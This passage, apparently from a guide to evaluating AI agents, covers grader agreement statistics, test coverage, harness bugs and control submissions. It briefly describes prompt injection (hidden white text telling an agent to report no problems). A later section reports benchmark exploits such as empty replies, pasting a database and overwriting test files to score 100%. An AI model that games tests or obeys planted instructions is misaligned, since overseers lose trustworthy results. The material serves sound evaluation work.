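| Who grades | Met/unmet or other categories | Ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | Continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two people grade every item | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | Intraclass correlation |
| Three or more people, the same number for each item | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha |
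| The number of graders varies, or verdicts are missing | Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha | Krippendorff's alpha |

The second row also applies when graders rotate. If any three of a firm's twelve audit managers grade each memo, Fleiss' kappa works because every memo has the same number of graders.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among the graders, $D_o$, with the disagreement that chance would produce, $D_e$:

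$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level and negative if graders disagree more than chance would predict. The developer chooses how to measure the distance between two verdicts, so on an ordered scale alpha can weight disagreements by size, as weighted kappa does. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work rather than from the graders.

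None of these statistics suits repeated runs of a single LLM judge, although four papers in Caban's survey used them that way.

Of the 55 papers in the survey, Caban counted 26 without a chance-corrected figure. The real number may be 31, because that count excludes five papers that reported only raw agreement. Another 11 used a statistic that didn't fit their design, two chose a suitable one but didn't explain how to interpret it, and 11 did everything right. Caban picked the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so these proportions do not describe the whole field. Five of the 55 did no grading of their own, so they had nothing to report.

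Caban checked these classifications against those of three language models. The four graders reached an alpha of 0.834 on which statistic a paper reported, but only 0.536 on whether that statistic suited the design. The reported statistic is printed in the paper, whereas judging its suitability requires interpretation. Criteria for professional work also differ in how much interpretation they require.

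How high should agreement be? Caban proposes these minimum values for alpha:

| Use of the scores | Minimum alpha |
|---|---|
| Exploring what a system can do | 0.67 |
| Scoring safety, bias or risk | 0.70 |
| Deciding on deployment, compliance or regulatory reports | 0.80 |

The lowest value comes from Krippendorff, who treats it as the minimum for tentative conclusions and 0.80 as the standard for reliable ones. Matching the values to uses is Caban's own judgement, but it seems reasonable. Human labels can reach the highest level when the criteria are concrete, as they did in RuVerBench and BankerVerifierBench, where kappas were above 0.8. Calculating agreement for each group of criteria is worthwhile, because a good overall figure can hide a criterion on which the experts hardly agree.

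### What physicians disagree about

Medical criteria often produce much lower agreement. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met one of 34 criteria. The judgements covered 29,511 pairs of response and criterion, usually with two physicians per pair, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

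The physicians' agreement is weaker than it may sound, because they marked 77% of the criteria as met. Two people guessing at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians' kappa would be only around 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the verdicts among its sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the verdict | 2.4% |
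| Which criterion it concerned | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means that few of them were generally strict or lenient. Replacing the outliers would therefore barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion affects how often responses pass but explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

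Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians' varying reactions to particular cases. That seems too strong, because their calculation has no separate term for the case, so the 81.8% also includes differences between responses that clearly meet a criterion and responses that clearly don't. For verdicts of met or unmet, the variation within cases is half the rate at which pairs of graders disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. With this rough correction, disagreement over the same case would account for about 60% of all variation, which is still by far the largest source.

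The most useful result concerns uncertainty. For 8,526 of the cases, HealthBench also records whether physicians had found the conversation uncertain, and in what way:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were 28.0 to 72.0 when information was missing or unclear and 13.2 to 86.8 when it wasn't, an odds ratio of 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference, with a ratio of 1.01. Physicians can presumably agree that a reply should admit uncertainty when medicine has no firm answer, but if the patient's age is missing, each may picture a different patient. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study described doing this.

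Developers can act on this by having an expert read each case before the panel does and list any facts a grader would have to guess. This will not remove most of the disagreement, because the three categories explain only about 3% of the variation in it. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. No physician in the dataset judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsies again gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Developers could measure this inconsistency with little extra work by giving each panellist a few cases twice.

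Disagreement among physicians also limits an LLM judge's measured accuracy. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, and both rates were between 55% and 75%. When two physicians give opposite verdicts, any judge must contradict one of them. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore suggest reporting a judge's accuracy separately for cases where physicians agree and cases where they disagree. Most of the contested cases here have no majority verdict to compare with, because 94.1% of all cases had exactly two graders. Adding a third grader to the split cases would provide one.

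### When experts disagree on principle

Jafari and colleagues found disagreement among psychiatrists that a third vote would not settle. Three psychiatrists gave 360 replies from four language models a score from 1 to 5 on each of eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. The single-rater intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.269 over all ratings, so only about 27% of the variation in one psychiatrist's scores reflected differences between the replies. For individual qualities, the ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

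The psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes would be most serious. On replies that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations, their scores differed from their shared mean by an average of 0.60 points on a five-point scale. The average was 0.57 for replies about self-harm and 0.46 for replies about behaviour related to ADHD. The difference between the suicide and ADHD figures is small but statistically significant (p = 0.02).

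The psychiatrists' scores deviated by only half a point on average, so they were not constantly at opposite ends of the scale. Part of the reason the ICC is still so low is that it also falls when the pieces of work are similar in quality, because graders then have little real variation to detect.

The usual remedy for unreliable ratings is to average more of them. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

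$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For three psychiatrists with *r* = 0.269, this gives

$$R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.269}{1 + 2 \times 0.269} = \frac{0.807}{1.538} \approx 0.52$$

To find how many raters a target *R* requires, the formula can be solved for *k*:

$$k = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

To reach a reliability of 0.80, the panel would need eleven psychiatrists (0.585/0.054, or about 10.9). For the quality with the lowest reliability, 0.087, it would need about 42.

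That quality was how well a reply set boundaries and acknowledged an AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so 332 of the 360 received a 2. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second scored 4. Krippendorff's alpha for the quality was −0.203, which means there was less agreement than expected by chance.

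The formula assumes that raters' deviations are independent and tend to cancel out. The psychiatrists' deviations don't, because each psychiatrist consistently applied a different standard. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which neither standard supports. With eleven psychiatrists the average would be steadier, but it would mostly reflect how many followers of each standard the developer happened to recruit.

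Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would help. They argue that long discussions may produce conformity, and that adjudication would force someone to give up a defensible clinical approach. Adjudication also presupposes a correct answer, and one of their psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Caban instead concludes from the same results that the quality is not specified well enough to measure.

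For boundaries, Caban's diagnosis seems more useful. The developer could replace the scale with two criteria, "The reply states that it comes from an AI and not a professional" and "The reply suggests professional help." Both psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a reply meets each criterion. They would still disagree about whether a good reply must meet the first, but that is a policy question that the clinic or company offering the service can decide openly, recording its decision in the specification.

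This solution won't work for every quality. The psychiatrists also had to estimate how likely a reply was to cause harm, which depends on a user they couldn't see. For such qualities, Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to describe their clinical approach before they start, and reporting each approach's ratings separately. They would also treat strong disagreement as a sign that a person should review similar replies when the system is in use. If a tool has a known purpose, such as a crisis line, the developer can give more weight to experts whose approach suits it.

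The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, so it shows that this kind of disagreement exists but not how common it is. A sensible test for an audit firm is to ask the two managers to explain a sample of their split verdicts on item 8. If each manager is consistent in the reason they give, another vote is unlikely to help, and the firm should decide which standard it wants.

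### Comparing the work with a professional's

Experts can also judge which of two deliverables is better without any criteria. In GDPval, professionals from the relevant occupation saw the request, the source files and unlabelled deliverables, one of which a human expert had produced. For most models, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, with three graders for each of three attempts.

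Expert panels capture qualities that are hard to write down, but graders agree only moderately. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Agreement between human graders was 70.8%. Two people guessing at random, with the same rates of wins, ties and losses, would average at least 50% agreement, so agreement corrected for chance is at most about 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and similar statistics less applicable to ordered scores, although weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can both handle them.

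Human grading is also expensive. A grader's first comparison for a task took 109 minutes on average, which costs $86 at median wages. The task itself took a professional 404 minutes, worth $361. At $86 per comparison, a panel of eleven would cost nearly $950 for a single piece of work, and 1,980 comparisons for one model would cost about $170,000. Later gradings of the same task are probably quicker, but experienced professionals also charge more than the median wage.

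OpenAI therefore built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, about five points less than human graders agreed with each other, and it agreed with them less often when grading OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader could not grade them reliably, for example because they needed internet access or a programming language other than Python. They still recommend grading by human experts as the main method.

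Agreement with human experts doesn't seem to have changed much with newer models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare deliverables from GLM 5.2 with those of professionals. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (71.9%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is also a small, cheap model, so a leading one might do better.

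The models under test have improved far more. In October 2025, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave these figures:

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

At this level, comparison with a professional's work no longer separates the best models well. The results published with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026 do not include GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested replacing the human deliverables with those of stronger models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks models against one another by Elo rating, the system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1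 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 25 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. An Elo rating also doesn't show how a model compares with a professional.

Neither kind of comparison shows whether the work is fit to use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to examine GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. These experts most often judged the work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings called it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that called it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. The experts did not examine the deliverables that had won, so some of those may also contain serious errors.

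## How much of the specification a test suite exercises

A grader can check only the assertions it receives, on the cases the developer has prepared, so an agent can pass every test and still break rules that no test checked. Coverage is the share of the specification's requirements that the tests exercise. It is easy to overstate because people use the word for several different things.

### Four meanings of coverage

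A developer who says that a test suite covers a requirement may mean any of these:

1. The requirement has an assertion.
2. At least one test case meets the assertion's condition.
3. The run leaves enough evidence for a verdict.
4. The assertion fails when the work violates the requirement.

Item 7 of the audit memo for Marlow Tools forbids the memo to call the control effective while an exception remains unexplained. The item can reach the first stage but fail at any later one. If every test case had a clean sample, the item would never apply. If the software saved the results table but discarded the memo, the grader would have nothing to read. If the judge looked only for the word "effective", it would pass a memo that concluded the control "worked as intended throughout the year".

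A ledger with one row for each requirement keeps these stages apart. Suppose the audit firm's manual on payment controls contains 40 requirements, and the developer counts how many reach each stage:

| Stage | Requirements | Share of 40 | Example of a requirement that gets no further than the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the manual | 40 | 100% | |
| Has an assertion | 32 | 80% | Keep client data out of web searches |
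| A test case meets its condition | 24 | 60% | Report payments to relatives of the approver (no test file contains one) |
| The evidence permits a verdict | 20 | 50% | Take the approval log from the system, not from the finance manager (the trajectory doesn't show who supplied it) |
| The assertion catches a planted error | 15 | 37.5% | Do not call the control effective while an exception remains unexplained (the judge looks for one word) |

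The firm has tested only 37.5% of its manual, though it could truthfully say that it has assertions for 80%. To close the gaps, eight requirements need an assertion, eight need a new test case, four need a better record of the run, and five need a better assertion or grader.

A pass rate does not show any of this. If the agent passes all 20 assertions that receive a verdict, it scores 100%, even though half of the manual did not affect the score. Five of those passes are also very weak evidence of good work, because the same assertions passed work with a known fault.

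The percentages weight all requirements equally, though requirements are seldom equally important. The 25 untested requirements could be minor points of layout, or they could include the one rule that would lose the firm its client if broken. It therefore helps to list the untested requirements by name, starting with any gates.

### Coverage of written instructions

Tan and colleagues measured something close to the third stage for agent skills, using SkillsBench, a benchmark with 87 tasks and 202 skills. The skills come from public repositories, marketplaces and partners and are meant for reuse, so a single task may need only part of a skill.

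After extraction and human audit, the 202 skills yielded 4,283 constraints in the "When …, the agent shall …" form, or about 21 per skill. Some skills serve several tasks, so there are 5,298 task-constraint pairs, an average of about 61 per task.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then labeled one constraint at a time, given the full trajectory of an agent's run. The label was "not covered" if the constraint's condition had not arisen, and otherwise "pass" or "fail", depending on what the agent did. Both "pass" and "fail" count as covered, because the test exercised the instruction even if the agent broke it. The agent's own statement that it had complied did not count as evidence unless the constraint was about that statement.

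The method has no label for cases where a condition arose but the run's record has too little evidence to judge the agent's behaviour. If the trajectory shows no sign of the required behaviour, the verdict is "fail". That is correct if the agent skipped the step, but a step that the software failed to record gets the same label. A developer who copies the method should add a fourth label for missing evidence.

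Tan and colleagues checked the judge on 359 pairs of a constraint and a trajectory, which two people labelled independently:

| Decision | Two people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Covered or not covered | 98.05% (kappa 0.961) | 88.58% (kappa 0.770) |
| Not covered, pass or fail | 95.54% (kappa 0.924) | 81.89% (kappa 0.695) |

People easily agree on these decisions, and the judge is clearly worse at them. It was wrong about coverage in 41 of the 359 cases. If all its errors went in one direction, the measured coverage would be about 11 percentage points too high or too low. The sample came only from runs of the most successful agent, so the judge may be less accurate on other agents' runs.

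The full measurement covered five combinations of agent software and model, with three runs of every task:

| Model and agent software | Constraints covered | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenHands | 45.5% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands | 43.7% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 41.6% | 37.6% |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 38.7% | 52.9% |

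More than half of the instructions had no bearing on any given result. The figures are low partly because Tan and colleagues count a constraint as half covered if one task exercises it and another doesn't, whereas a developer would usually be satisfied with one good test of it. Counting each constraint once would raise the coverage of a single round of runs, but to no more than about 56% even in the highest row.

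The same 87 tasks gave different coverage with different agents, because many conditions, like the one for using Excel formulas, depend on what the agent chooses to do. A developer who changes the model may lose coverage without changing any tests. Coverage of conditions that depend on the facts of the case, like those for items 5 and 6 of the audit memo, doesn't vary with the agent.

Prohibitions can instead inflate the coverage figure. If the condition for "keep client names out of web searches" is the whole task, the rule counts as covered, and passed, even in a run where the agent never searched the web. Using "When the agent searches the web" as the condition gives a more accurate count.

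Agents could solve a task without following all of its instructions. Successful runs satisfied 73.3% of the constraints that applied, compared with 69.5% in unsuccessful runs. Even if some of the recorded violations were the judge's errors, SkillsBench's tests evidently accept a lot of work that departs from the written procedure. Such departures are harmless in many coding tasks, but in an audit the procedure is itself a requirement, and tests of the outcome alone would not detect them.

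### Stressing the instructions that agents ignored

Failed constraints can also show whether a task went wrong because the skill lacked the necessary advice or because the agent didn't follow it. In one task, an agent had to fill a spreadsheet with information about PDF files. The skill explained how to load a PDF reader and then read a file's metadata, but the agent didn't load the reader and made up a creator for one of the files.

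Tan and colleagues collected such violations from each agent's failed tasks. A second judge picked out those that had plausibly contributed to the failure. A language model then rewrote the skill to stress the neglected instruction, for example by turning it into a checklist item or a required step. This added no new information about how to solve the task. The agents tried each task three more times, and an attempt counted as a success if it passed SkillsBench's original tests.

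On average, 16.0% of these attempts succeeded. The rate was 30.7% for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 7.0% for OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash, so stronger models seem to benefit more from the emphasis.

Some of this improvement probably has nothing to do with the rewriting. The agent had failed these tasks in a single run, and an agent whose results vary will pass some of them on another try with the old skill. Repeating each attempt three times makes the new success rate steadier, but it doesn't show what the old skill would have achieved. For a fair comparison, a developer should run the same failed tasks three more times with the old skill before crediting any rewritten instruction, which is a small experiment.

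### Coverage of the program around the model

Software developers have measured code coverage for decades, and agents contain plenty of code. The program around the language model, called the harness, sends messages to the model, runs the tools it requests and stores the results. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the harnesses of ten widely used agent systems and the tests their developers had written.

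The researchers used three standard measures. Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that at least one test runs. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes at decision points, such as the true and false sides of an if-statement, that at least one test reaches. For the mutation score, a tool introduces many faults, each through a small change to the code. The score is the share of these faults that make at least one test fail.

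Xiong and colleagues paid special attention to code whose behaviour depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool request and decides whether to allow it. This code contains 22% of the lines on average but 32% of the branches. The results for it varied enormously:

| System | Purpose | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Coding | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
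| OpenClaw | General | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| Browser Use | Browser automation | 28.30% | 25.48% | 25.23% |
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| *Average of all ten* | | *44.27%* | *41.18%* | *33.60%* |

The surviving faults correspond to two of the gaps in the ledger. About 38% of all faults were in code that no test ran, like a requirement without a test case. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran but failed to detect, like a planted error that an assertion misses. The tests therefore missed roughly four in ten of the faults they reached, so line coverage is a poor guide to how many faults a suite can find.

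Xiong and colleagues also classified 700 decision points by hand. The tests reached every outcome for 25.57% of them, some outcomes for 24.57%, and none for 49.86%. They reached every outcome for 38% of the decision points in code that handles tool requests, 18% in code that recovers from errors, and 14% in code that coordinates the agent's work. Tool requests follow a fixed format, so a developer can easily write varied examples. To test error recovery, the developer has to recreate the situation in which the error occurs.

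Kimi Code's developers built reusable helpers that imitate the model's replies, replay whole sequences of interaction and stand in for outside services. OpenClaw's tests also use many imitations, but its developers set them up case by case, so each new situation takes more work to test than it does in Kimi Code.

### What the added tests found

To see whether the gaps mattered, Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, a tool that uses a language model to write tests for the neglected code. They ran it on the latest versions of the systems, targeting 100 functions in each codebase, and inspected the failures by hand. The tests exposed 122 real bugs, of which 88 were new. The systems' developers had confirmed 69 of the new bugs when the study appeared. Another 11 of the new bugs were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports.

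One of the confirmed bugs would worry a law firm because it left secrets in a saved file. Browser Use saves a history of the agent's actions and is supposed to replace passwords and other secrets with a placeholder. The code checked text in a list but not text in a list within another list, which is how a program might store the rows of a table. HarnessTester's test put a fake credential in such a row, saved the history, searched the file and found the credential.

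The generated tests still missed most faults. Given the locations of 250 bugs that developers had fixed, HarnessTester wrote tests that revealed 43 of them. The best existing test generators revealed two.

All of these figures describe the program, not the professional content of what the agent produces. Tests of a harness usually replace the model with scripted replies, so they don't test the model's judgement. A suite could run every line and branch without testing whether the agent would call Marlow Tools' control effective. But a suite that checks only the memo would probably not detect a leaked password, and if the harness dropped the last row of a long table, a developer might blame the model for missing a payment. An agent that handles client work needs both kinds of test, and a developer should report their coverage separately.

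### What developers usually test

Two broader studies suggest that developers have concentrated on the program. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and recorded which kinds of test each one contained:

| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
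| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt injection or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions for the agent in material it will read. For example, the other side could use white text in its draft contract to tell the agent to report no problems. An agent that reads documents from outside the firm is exposed to this, so the last row is the most worrying for professional work.

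A project counts in the table if it has even one such test file. Dai and colleagues stress that their counts show whether a practice is present, not whether it works. The figures therefore provide evidence about only the first of the ledger's four stages.

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, collected test functions from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them, then classified a sample by the part of the agent each one tests. More than 70% of the testing effort went to predictable parts such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went to the part where the model plans what to do, and about 1% of the tests concerned prompts.

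Hasan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented home assistant. When a user says "It's too dark to read", the assistant switches on the lights. Then the provider updates the model without notice, and the assistant asks whether the user would like the reading lamp on instead of switching on the lights. The program's code hasn't changed, so its ordinary tests still pass.

The figure for prompts may be too low. Hasan and colleagues counted only Python functions in files whose names begin with "test_", and many developers keep their prompt evaluations elsewhere, such as in Promptfoo configuration files. Half of the projects Dai and colleagues studied had evaluations or something similar. In both studies, though, conventional tests dominate.

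The tools may be part of the reason. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that general test frameworks such as PyTest have no built-in support for assertions about an agent's trajectory or outputs that vary between runs. Developers have to build that support or adopt a specialized tool, which takes longer than testing a function that always returns the same result.

### When nobody knows the total

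A coverage figure is a fraction whose denominator is often less certain than its numerator. Code coverage has a fixed denominator because anyone can count the lines of a program, but the number of requirements in a specification depends on who reads it and how.

Readers can miss requirements. A human audit like Tan and colleagues' removes false candidates but is worse at finding instructions that the language model overlooked, because those never appear among the candidates. Each omission lowers the total and makes coverage look higher. If the audit firm's manual contained 50 requirements instead of the 40 counted, the 15 tested would be 30% of the total, not 37.5%.

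A developer can estimate the number of omissions by having two people extract the requirements independently. Suppose one finds *a* requirements, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists. If the two work independently and all requirements are equally easy to find, the total is about

$$\hat{N} = \frac{ab}{m}$$

With 36 requirements on one list, 30 on the other and 27 on both, the estimated total is 36 × 30/27, or 40. The combined lists contain 39, so about one is missing. The true number of omissions is probably higher, because both readers are likely to overlook the same obscure requirements, such as those in footnotes.

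The total also depends on how finely someone divides the text. Suppose the developer splits five of the 15 tested requirements into three parts each, and every part passes the same checks. Coverage then rises from 15 of 40 requirements (37.5%) to 25 of 50 (50%) without any new test. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same list of requirements.

Some requirements, like the warning about Anna's deadline for selling her condo, are not in the text. A test suite can cover every written requirement and still miss these, and no formula can estimate how many there are.

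### Estimating the number of paths

Some developers measure how many of an agent's possible courses of action their tests have explored. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines five kinds of coverage for agents, two of which have totals that are easy to count. Tool coverage is the share of the agent's tools that it used during testing, and model coverage is the share of the intended language models that the developer has tested.

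Path coverage is harder. A path is the sequence of actions and tool calls in one run, and an open-ended agent may have infinitely many. If the developer has defined the agent's workflow as a graph, a program can count the paths up to a chosen length. Otherwise, Bhardwaj suggests a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area when they have seen only some of them. If the tests have produced *d* different paths, of which *f*₁ occurred exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is

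$$\hat{P} = d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Many paths that occur only once suggest that many others have not occurred yet. Suppose 100 runs produce 20 different paths, of which eight occur once and four occur twice. The estimated total is 20 + 8²/(2 × 4), or 28, so estimated path coverage is 20/28, or 71%.

Suppose the next run takes a new path. The tests have now produced 21 paths, nine of which occurred once. The estimated total rises to 21 + 81/8, or about 31, and coverage falls to 67% even though the developer has tested more. Bhardwaj notes that such falls can happen and that they shrink as the number of observed paths grows. A team that required path coverage never to fall would penalize its testers for finding new paths.

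The estimate also covers only the kinds of situation in the test cases. If no case contains a payment to a relative of the approver, the paths that such a payment would trigger cannot appear, and the formula cannot account for them. Path coverage also separates runs that a professional would treat as the same. For example, opening the approval log before the bank's records and opening them in the reverse order count as two paths, even if the manual allows either order.

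Path coverage is thus useful mainly for finding unexpected behaviour, which a person can then compare with the specification. For the specification itself, a count accompanied by a list of the requirements is more informative than a percentage. The audit firm could report "15 of the 40 requirements in the manual of 1 October 2026" and name the other 25. If a client's complaint later reveals an unwritten requirement, the developer should add it to the list even before there is a test for it. Coverage then falls from 37.5% to 36.6%, which is more accurate.

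## Checking that an assertion fails when it should

In the audit firm's ledger, five of the 20 assertions that received a verdict passed work with a known fault. A developer can find such assertions in advance by giving the graders work whose correct verdicts are already clear. This should include plainly good work, plainly worthless work, and good work with a single error.

### Control submissions

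A control submission is an output that the developer prepares to test the graders, with no agent involved. The reference memo for Marlow Tools is one, and it should meet all eight assertions. These four are also worth preparing:

| Control | Version for Marlow Tools | Expected verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Empty output | The blank memo template | All unmet except item 7 |
| Fluent but wrong | A polished memo on another client, whose control worked | All unmet |
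| Repeats the criteria | "This memo gives the population, explains exceptions where possible and proposes a suitable next step" | All unmet except item 7 |
| Valid but unusual | A correct memo that opens with its conclusion, puts the results table in an appendix and says "we could not find out why payment 17 left early" | All met |

The blank template passes item 7 because that item only forbids the memo from calling the control effective. The item is sound, but passing it means little unless the memo reaches a conclusion. The developer can add an assertion that requires a conclusion, and give credit for item 7 only if the memo passes both.

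Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, ran similar controls on 81 German public-law exam cases, with three language models as judges. The reference solution scored 100 on every case. The reference solution to a different case scored 0, even though it was expert legal prose, and so did an answer that repeated the facts. Zubaer and colleagues point out that these are easy cases. The judges had the right solution in front of them, so they needed no legal judgement to spot the wrong one. The controls show that the judges can score answers at the two ends of the scale, but not that an answer scored 60 is better than one scored 50.

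A half-finished output is a harder control than an empty or unrelated one, and it looks more like an agent's real failures. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that grades code changes at Meta by comparing them with the change engineers had accepted. On 142 tasks, the grader passed the accepted change every time and never passed a change that added only a comment, a change from another task, or padding of the right length. But it passed submissions containing only the first half of the accepted change's files 8–28% of the time.

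Shahidi and colleagues also broke the grader on purpose. One broken version read only the agent's account of its work and never the code. It passed 90–96% of attempts, depending on the agent's model, while the real grader passed 64–73%. Its average scores still ranked the stronger models above the weaker ones, so a developer who checks only whether a grader ranks models sensibly would not notice that it ignores the work. Testing the grader on a submission in which the agent claims success but has done no work would reveal the problem. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of biological image analysis, includes such a submission, a report that describes a complete analysis but comes with no output files. Its judge correctly found no evidence for any rubric item.

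Known-good controls can be too conventional to reveal that an assertion fails good work. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, graded runs with both code and an LLM judge. The code passed every human demonstration, the judge passed 97.8% of them, and both rejected every empty run. But they disagreed on 253 of 3,689 real agent runs. A person who reviewed some disagreements from an earlier version of the tasks agreed with the judge on 34 of 36 runs that only the judge had passed. So the code had failed good work, perhaps because agents reached the goal in ways the demonstrators had not.

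The valid but unusual control is meant to catch such false fails. An expert should write it from the materials the agent receives, without seeing the reference. In an expert review of 58 of the Meta grader's verdicts, five were wrong. All five were fails on tasks whose descriptions left out details of the accepted change. Someone who has read the reference would tend to include such details without noticing that the task never asked for them.

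### Agents that passed by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten widely used agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the source of the airline result that Caban cites. One of the benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. The benchmark counted these tasks as successes if the records stayed the same, so an agent that returned empty responses passed all of them, which made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, which tried to help the customers, passed only 35% of the airline tasks.

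On another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the grader searched the reply for a piece of text from the database, so an agent could pass by pasting in the whole database. In WebArena, an LLM judge accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A". In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything.

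Zhu and colleagues found that seven of the ten benchmarks had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or could not pass even with it. Seven had graders that could misjudge the result, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The audit dates from July 2025, so some benchmarks may have changed since.

Impossible requests are worth keeping in the suite because professionals have to refuse some things. The test should require evidence that the agent handled the request, for example that it looked up the ticket and told the customer which rule prevents the change. As with the billing extensions, the suite also needs a companion case in which the rules allow the change. Printing the score of an agent that does nothing next to every other score helps too. It would have shown readers that a result of 35% was below the 38% scored by doing nothing.

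### Planting an error

Most agent mistakes take up only a line or two of an otherwise competent document. To test whether an assertion catches such mistakes, a developer can insert one into a good answer and check whether the assertion then fails. Software engineers do the same with programs, and the mutation scores of agents' code come from this practice.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mubric*, automated this method to improve rubrics that a language model had written. The steps work equally well by hand:

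1. **Choose an error type.** Mubric has a catalogue of 201. To build it, a language model compared 1,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, listed what was wrong with the worse one, and grouped the faults into types that can recur in other tasks, such as omitting required content or breaking a chain of reasoning. Each type has a condition for when it applies and an instruction for inserting it.
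2. **Insert it into a reference answer.** Each altered copy gets one error, and the rest of the text stays the same, so any change in the score has only one likely cause.
3. **Confirm that it matters.** A separate check establishes that the error is present and makes the answer worse for this task.
4. **Score both versions with the same rubric.** Mubric's judge gives each item 0 to 4 points, and the weighted total runs from 0 to 100. The rubric has caught the error if the total falls by at least 8 points or any one item by at least 2. If neither happens, the judge scores the case three more times, and the majority decides.
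5. **Revise the rubric if the score barely drops.** The editing model can clarify a criterion, change its weight or add a new one. It has to write a general requirement, not a rule about the planted sentence.
6. **Score both versions again.** Mubric keeps the revision only if it penalizes the planted errors better than the old rubric did.

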